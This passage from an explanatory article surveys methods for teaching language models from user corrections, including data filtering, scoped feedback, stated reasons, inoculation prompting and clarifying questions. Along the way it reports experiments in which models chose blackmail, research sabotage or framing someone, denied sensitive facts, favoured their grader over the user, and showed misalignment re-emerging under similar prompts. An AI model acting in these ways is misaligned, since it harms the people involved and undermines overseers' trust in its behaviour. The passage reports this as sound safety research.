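Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found much the same pattern with open models. After training on replies from Google's Gemma, a Nemotron model chose blackmail in 25.8% of test runs. Deleting the roleplay prompts barely changed the rate (26.2%), but having a Qwen model rewrite the replies reduced it to 8.7%.

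In another of Conmy's tests, a Llama model trained on Qwen's replies learned to deny about 35% of documented facts that are politically sensitive in China. Only four of the 20,000 training examples concerned such subjects, so there was almost nothing to delete. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers cut the rate to about 5%. Conmy compares this kind of fix to whack-a-mole because it removes one symptom without addressing the cause.

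#### When deleting does work

Filtering works better when the bad examples come from a separate source. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Another model then picked 6,000 examples to delete, 5,837 of which were the risky advice, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to zero.

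The same method mostly failed on an assistant's ordinary habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument. Deleting the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit usually worked no better than deleting 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept using the phrase. Removing all the bold type from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type either. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering did make less common.

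Rosser and colleagues think that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's replies brings out that character. In support of this, training on coding problems alone also produced the habits to some degree, except refusal. They used a small model and 1% of the usual fine-tuning data, so a full training run might give different results.

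These results favour training a model on users' edits over bare verdicts such as a thumbs-down. If a system uses a thumbs-down only to drop a reply from its training data, it loses an example that the user's edited version would have replaced.

### Good conduct is not the same as what the user wanted

OpenAI's results could mean that the model learned the intent behind its training and applied it elsewhere, or only that the training made it better behaved in general. Both explanations predict higher scores for honesty and safety, so a rise in those scores is little evidence for one over the other.

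The difference matters because two people can want opposite things without either wanting anything bad. A user might delete the caveats from a summary because the boss has already read the full report. Training that rewards metacognitive transparency encourages a model to show its doubts. This could make the model more honest by most standards but worse at writing this user's summaries. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the traits in their paper are a starting point for research and don't settle which values an AI should have.

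Some of the traits might still help a model learn from corrections. Corrigibility includes asking what the user intends, and situational attunement involves recognising the user's situation and limits. If training strengthens these traits, the model might interpret a user's correction better even though the training contained nothing about that user. The closest evidence is a test of instruction-following, on which the score rose only from 16.4% to 17.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Following an explicit instruction is also easier than working out the reason for an edit.

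A model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing program that was rewarded during training for collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and its training score couldn't show the mistake because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

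### An experiment that could tell them apart

A suitable experiment would use two people whose wishes conflict but are equally reasonable. Suppose Ana wants no emojis in emails to her boss but likes them in emails to clients. Ben's boss enjoys emojis and his clients don't, so he wants the reverse. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Ana and Ben correct the same set of drafts, and the researchers keep the same number of corrections from each.
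2. The researchers train one copy of a model on Ana's corrections and another on Ben's.
3. Both copies answer the same new requests, including kinds of message that neither person has corrected.
4. Ana and Ben each score the answers of both copies without knowing which copy wrote them.

The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented scores out of 100.

| Copy and scorer | General improvement only | Intent learned |
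|---|---|---|
| Ana's copy, scored by Ana | 70 | 85 |
| Ana's copy, scored by Ben | 70 | 55 |
| Ben's copy, scored by Ben | 70 | 85 |
| Ben's copy, scored by Ana | 70 | 55 |

The average score is 70 in both columns, so a single overall score couldn't distinguish them. The useful measure is how much better each copy does with its own corrector than with the other person:

D = ½ × [(S(Ana, Ana) − S(Ana, Ben)) + (S(Ben, Ben) − S(Ben, Ana))]

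Here S(Ana, Ben) is the score Ben gives Ana's copy, and so on. D is 0 in the first column and 30 in the second. A third copy, trained on an equal amount of data about beneficial traits, would show how far good conduct alone can satisfy Ana and Ben individually.

Xu and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on Chatbot Arena. The best personalised method predicted real users' preferences better than a model trained on everyone's choices did. The models only had to choose between two finished replies to ordinary requests, so the result doesn't show whether a model would apply a correction to a new kind of task.

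A high D would still not show that a model had learned the goal behind a rule. To test this, researchers could change a fact that links the rule to the goal. Suppose Ana wants to look professional, and the researchers fine-tune her copy on documents stating that senior managers at her company now regard emails without emojis as rude. A copy that had learned her goal should start using emojis with her boss, but one that had learned only the rule should keep leaving them out.

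Højmark and colleagues use a similar method to find out whom a model is trying to please. They train it on documents describing what its grader and another authority, such as the user, each like, then observe which one it follows. They found that some models come to favour the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this result in Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. The same method could test whether Ana's copy follows her wishes or those of a grader who prefers polite, cautious answers. If it followed the grader whenever the two disagreed, its good scores would not be evidence that it had learned what she wanted.

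## How to make one correction say more

An experiment like the one with Ana and Ben could show whether a model had learned what each person wanted, but only after training. Before training, people can make a correction clearer by saying where it applies, giving the reason for it, explaining why a bad example is in the training data, or answering the model's questions.

### Saying where the correction applies

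Fine-tuning has to show a correction's scope through examples. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues proposed a way to produce those examples from one sentence of feedback. Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories of request to which it could apply.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope requests.
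3. A general collection of instructions supplies out-of-scope requests, which are the same for every piece of feedback.
4. The model that needs correcting answers all the requests without seeing the feedback.
5. The same model then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
6. Training teaches the model to prefer these revisions and to keep its original answers to all other requests.

The last step minimises a sum of three terms:

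loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

For a single in-scope request x, with original answer y⁻ and revision y⁺, the first term is

−log σ( log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π₀ gives the probabilities before training and π gives the current ones. At the start the two are equal, so the term is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the email without emojis and halves that of the original, the term falls to 0.22. The other two terms are supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly they preserve its old behaviour. These two terms provide the contrasting cases that a user who comments only on mistakes never gives.

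Stephan and colleagues tried the method on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The table's in-scope score measures how much better the model followed the feedback than before, with a maximum of 1. The other score is the average size of the change, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope requests, so lower is better.

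| Method | In scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, with examples from outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

According to the paper's abstract, C3PO reduced overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The averages in the table show a larger drop, of 0.35 points or about 70%, but they also show that the model followed the feedback somewhat less well where it applied.

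Protecting the model's old behaviour too strictly weakened the correction further. A model trained to match all its original word probabilities outside the feedback's scope, and not just its original answers, followed the feedback much less well within that scope. C3PO stores each correction in a small set of additional weights, and adding two of these sets together worked almost as well as using each alone.

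C3PO can't correct a misunderstanding of the feedback. GPT-4 sets the scope of the feedback, and the model's own revised answers serve as the examples of how to follow it. Stephan and colleagues show that, at one setting, perfect training would make the model answer in-scope requests just as it already does when told to revise its answers. If the model wrongly treats "no emojis" as ruling out exclamation marks too, training reinforces that mistake. The tests could easily miss a mistake about scope, because GPT-4 also wrote the in-scope and near-scope test requests and scored most of the answers.

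### Sorting ordinary feedback by scope

C3PO needs a clearly worded rule, but most users just reply to the draft in front of them. Two methods from 2026 learn from those replies.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how probable the model finds each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message. For word i of answer y to request x, followed by message o, the training signal is

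A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier words) / π(y_i | x, earlier words)]

When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative values, so training would make them less likely. The values were close to zero when the next message was an unrelated sum, so the model learned almost nothing from it.

A model trained with this method learns a style quickly. After a model was trained on 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. But the user wanted that style in every summary, so the test didn't measure whether the model could learn when a preference stops applying.

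Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address scope directly with a system called SLIFT. It splits a user's message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. If V is the set of all answers that fully satisfy the request, a point can be one of three things:

- A "Fix" is a property that every answer in V has, such as getting a fact right.
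- A "Spec" is a property that only some answers in V have, such as using an analogy from the kitchen.
- A "Null" gives no usable direction, like a request for an unrelated poem.

A complaint about the emoji in an email to the boss would probably count as a Spec, since an email with an emoji can still do what the user asked.

SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights. One learns the Fixes as default behaviour and writes the answer. The other learns from the Specs and decides whether to keep that answer or suggest a change. On MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback, the average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. Ministral reached only 51.1 when trained on Fixes and Specs together.

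The system also needed examples of when to leave an answer alone. Without them, Ministral's score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because it made unnecessary changes. C3PO uses near-scope requests for a similar purpose.

SLIFT is more flexible than C3PO, but Li, Pan and colleagues did not compare the two, so it is unclear which stays closer to the scope a user intended. SLIFT also relies on the model to sort the feedback correctly. Real feedback is harder to use than simulated feedback, since 97.0% of the simulated tasks came with fully usable feedback but only 50.4% of the tasks from real conversations did. When Ministral learned from the real conversations, its win rate on new requests from the same source rose by only about one percentage point.

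### Giving the reason

A user who writes "no emojis, because my boss finds them unprofessional" gives the model a reason it could not learn from any number of emoji corrections alone. That reason also applies to slang and to the first email to a director.

Like preference pairs, scores discard the explanation behind a judgment. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that the comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8. According to Tayal and colleagues, some early methods used a written critique to produce a better answer but trained only on that answer.

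Luo and colleagues instead train a model to produce an answer o from both the request x and the feedback c that the answer received:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

The first factor on the right is how likely the original model was to give this answer, and the second is how likely the answer was to receive this feedback. To use the trained model, a person adds the praise that the answer should earn, such as "professional and brief". In early experiments, the method matched or beat strong methods that use scores, but comparing feedback in words with scores doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

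Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of reasons more directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

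Both sets of examples showed the assistant making acceptable choices, so the difference must come from something else in the replies. The stated reasons are a plausible cause, but the replies may also have been better in other ways.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of these worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, so what it learned apparently carried over to new kinds of situation. The result depended heavily on having a model rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's written description of Claude's values. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

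Vahdat and Vaezipoor got no such benefit from adding a one-sentence reason to each stored command. The two results don't conflict, because their agents had to obey a command they could read, while Claude had to decide what to do in situations its training hadn't covered, where a reason is more useful.

Anthropic's result came from training on thousands of detailed examples about ethics, so it may not apply to a single explanation from one user. Anthropic was also testing its own models. A broad reason can also lead a model to change too much. If the model learns that the boss dislikes anything unprofessional, it might remove a friendly question about the boss's holiday that the user wanted to keep.

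### Explaining why a bad example is there

Training data often teaches an unwanted habit along with a useful one. Suppose a user on a train corrects three emails to their boss, and the edited versions have no emojis but are also very curt. A model trained on them could learn both habits.

Inoculation prompting is meant to separate the two. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted habit, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both features. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned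 to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of training shows how this could work. In each example, training raises the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. (These probabilities are made up.)

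The meaning of the instruction matters, as this account predicts. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the errors did not. In another test, the researchers taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish.

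#### How well it prevents spillover

The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but very rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues think the security-class requests in the original experiments worked the same way, by giving a reason for the flawed code.

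In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that an instruction tends to prevent more of an unwanted behaviour if it strongly brings out that behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each one. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out harmful behaviour often failed to do so, possibly because the original model refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

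#### When the behaviour returns

The unwanted behaviour may remain in the model and return under certain conditions. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could still make it misaligned, even though the instruction asks for the opposite of that behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues confirmed on three datasets that harmless instructions could trigger misalignment if they were similar in form to the one used in training. The effect was weaker when the model had written the training replies itself or when the replies included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. Further training on good examples doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a related experiment without inoculation, models trained on insecure code could still be misaligned when a prompt resembled that code, even after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

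Some triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it produces internal activity closer to that of the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that even when bad examples were labelled with an invented word that appears nowhere else, three prompts without the word also increased misalignment. The same prompts had made no difference before the model was trained on risky advice.

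For the emails from the train, a developer could add "Keep this email very short" during training and hope that the model learns only to avoid emojis. Adding "Don't use emojis" instead would have the opposite effect and might keep the model from learning what the user wanted to teach. Inoculation therefore requires knowing which habit is unwanted. Even then, it can have side effects. The instruction about Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, though not a Qwen model's.

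### Letting the model ask

A question can collect exactly the information that a correction leaves out. In the earlier example with three possible rules, one corrected email to the boss left a 23% chance that the user also didn't want emojis in emails to colleagues, and a 4% chance for messages to friends. The expected information from a yes-or-no question, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

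where p is the probability that the user says no. "Are emojis fine in emails to colleagues?" yields 0.78 bits on average. Asking about messages to friends yields only 0.24 bits, and asking about another email to the boss yields none.

Asking also takes the user's time. Without an answer, the model's best guess is that emojis are fine in emails to colleagues, and that guess has a 23% chance of being wrong. So asking is worthwhile if a mistake would bother the user more than about four times as much as the question would.

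*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* tested this approach in 2023. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 either asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for people to judge. It then predicted their answers to new cases.

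Some of the study's 388 participants answered the model's questions, while others described their own preferences or labelled examples. The questions often produced more useful information than either alternative. People also said that answering them took less effort and brought up points they hadn't thought of. A correction can't bring up such points, because it only covers what the user has already noticed.

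#### Whether models ask when they should

GPT-4 asked questions in that study because the researchers told it to. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined whether coding agents ask useful questions when they have a choice. They asked an agent to find the parts of a program that needed changing, but removed details from the originally precise request. A simulated user had the full version, so the agent could ask for what was missing.

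The researchers then trained an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, with rewards for finding the right parts, asking easy questions and asking them the way the user preferred. They counted a question as easy if the user could answer it from the full request. If the model asked no questions and its solution was wrong, they counted that as high effort for the user.

| Agent | Task score | Sessions that took the user little effort | Respected the user's wishes about questions |
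|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained only to do the task | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained with all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training a model only to finish tasks did not make it better at asking questions. A model trained with all three rewards learned to ask mainly when a request was vague. In a separate comparison on vague requests, an agent that could ask questions scored 64.5 after this training, while one trained without questions scored 44.1. Users in a follow-up study were also more satisfied with agents trained this way.

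GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Vague requests also differ somewhat from ambiguous corrections. A vague request often lacks something the agent needs, such as a file name. After an ambiguous correction, the model can fix the draft and carry on, so the ambiguity is easier to miss.

The system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) is closer to the correction problem. It stores rules about a user's preferences and tracks how often they lead to wrong choices. If failures rise far enough above their past level, a model examines them and decides whether to consult the user, then whether to change a rule. In one case, it changed "Always prioritize healthy options, when available" to a rule that drinks should be both healthy and cold. If the user's reply doesn't help, the system can leave its rules unchanged. Waiting for failures avoids unnecessary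 questions, but the user has to put up with some mistakes first.

#### Asking about a pattern of errors

A person can often describe an error more accurately after seeing several examples of it. Clarify, the 2024 system that helped an image classifier stop relying on water to recognise birds, makes use of this. It shows a person the images in one category that the classifier got right next to those it got wrong. The person then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

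Clarify uses another model, CLIP, to find the images that match the description. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, e_i and e_t, and measures how similar they are:

similarity = (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖)

The system shows the person how well the description separates the errors from the correct answers, so they can improve the description before the system retrains the classifier. Retraining adjusts how much each image counts based on whether it matches the description.

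Lee and colleagues also had an expert use Clarify on ImageNet, a large image collection. The expert found 31 groups of images that the classifier handled badly. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2%. Most of the errors in those groups remained, so describing a problem doesn't guarantee that retraining will fix it.

A writing assistant could do something similar by showing a user the drafts they edited beside those they sent unchanged. The user might then write that the assistant is often wrong in emails to senior people, a pattern that no single correction would have revealed. Clarify's task is easier, though, because every image has a known correct label, while the user may have sent some drafts without reading them.

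### What each approach asks of the user

| Approach | What the person supplies | Which error it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say where the correction applies | A sentence that sets its limits | Overgeneralisation | The model misreads the limits and trains on its mistake |
| Give the reason | The goal behind the change | Undergeneralisation | The model stretches a broad reason too far |
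| Explain a bad example | A description of the unwanted habit | Overgeneralisation of that habit | The habit returns in similar contexts |
| Let the model ask | An answer, or a description of a repeated error | Either, depending on the question | The model doesn't ask, or asks something the user can't easily answer |

Inoculation is mainly for developers, since few users know what else a model might learn from their edits. The other three approaches suit ordinary users and work well together. After the emoji correction, an assistant could ask, "Is this only for your boss, or for anyone senior?" The user might reply, "Anyone senior, because I want to look professional," which gives both the correction's scope and the reason for it.

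A system like C3PO could then use that reply to write in-scope and near-scope requests and show the user a few of them before training. If it had put the birthday email to a friend in the wrong group, the user could move it with one click.
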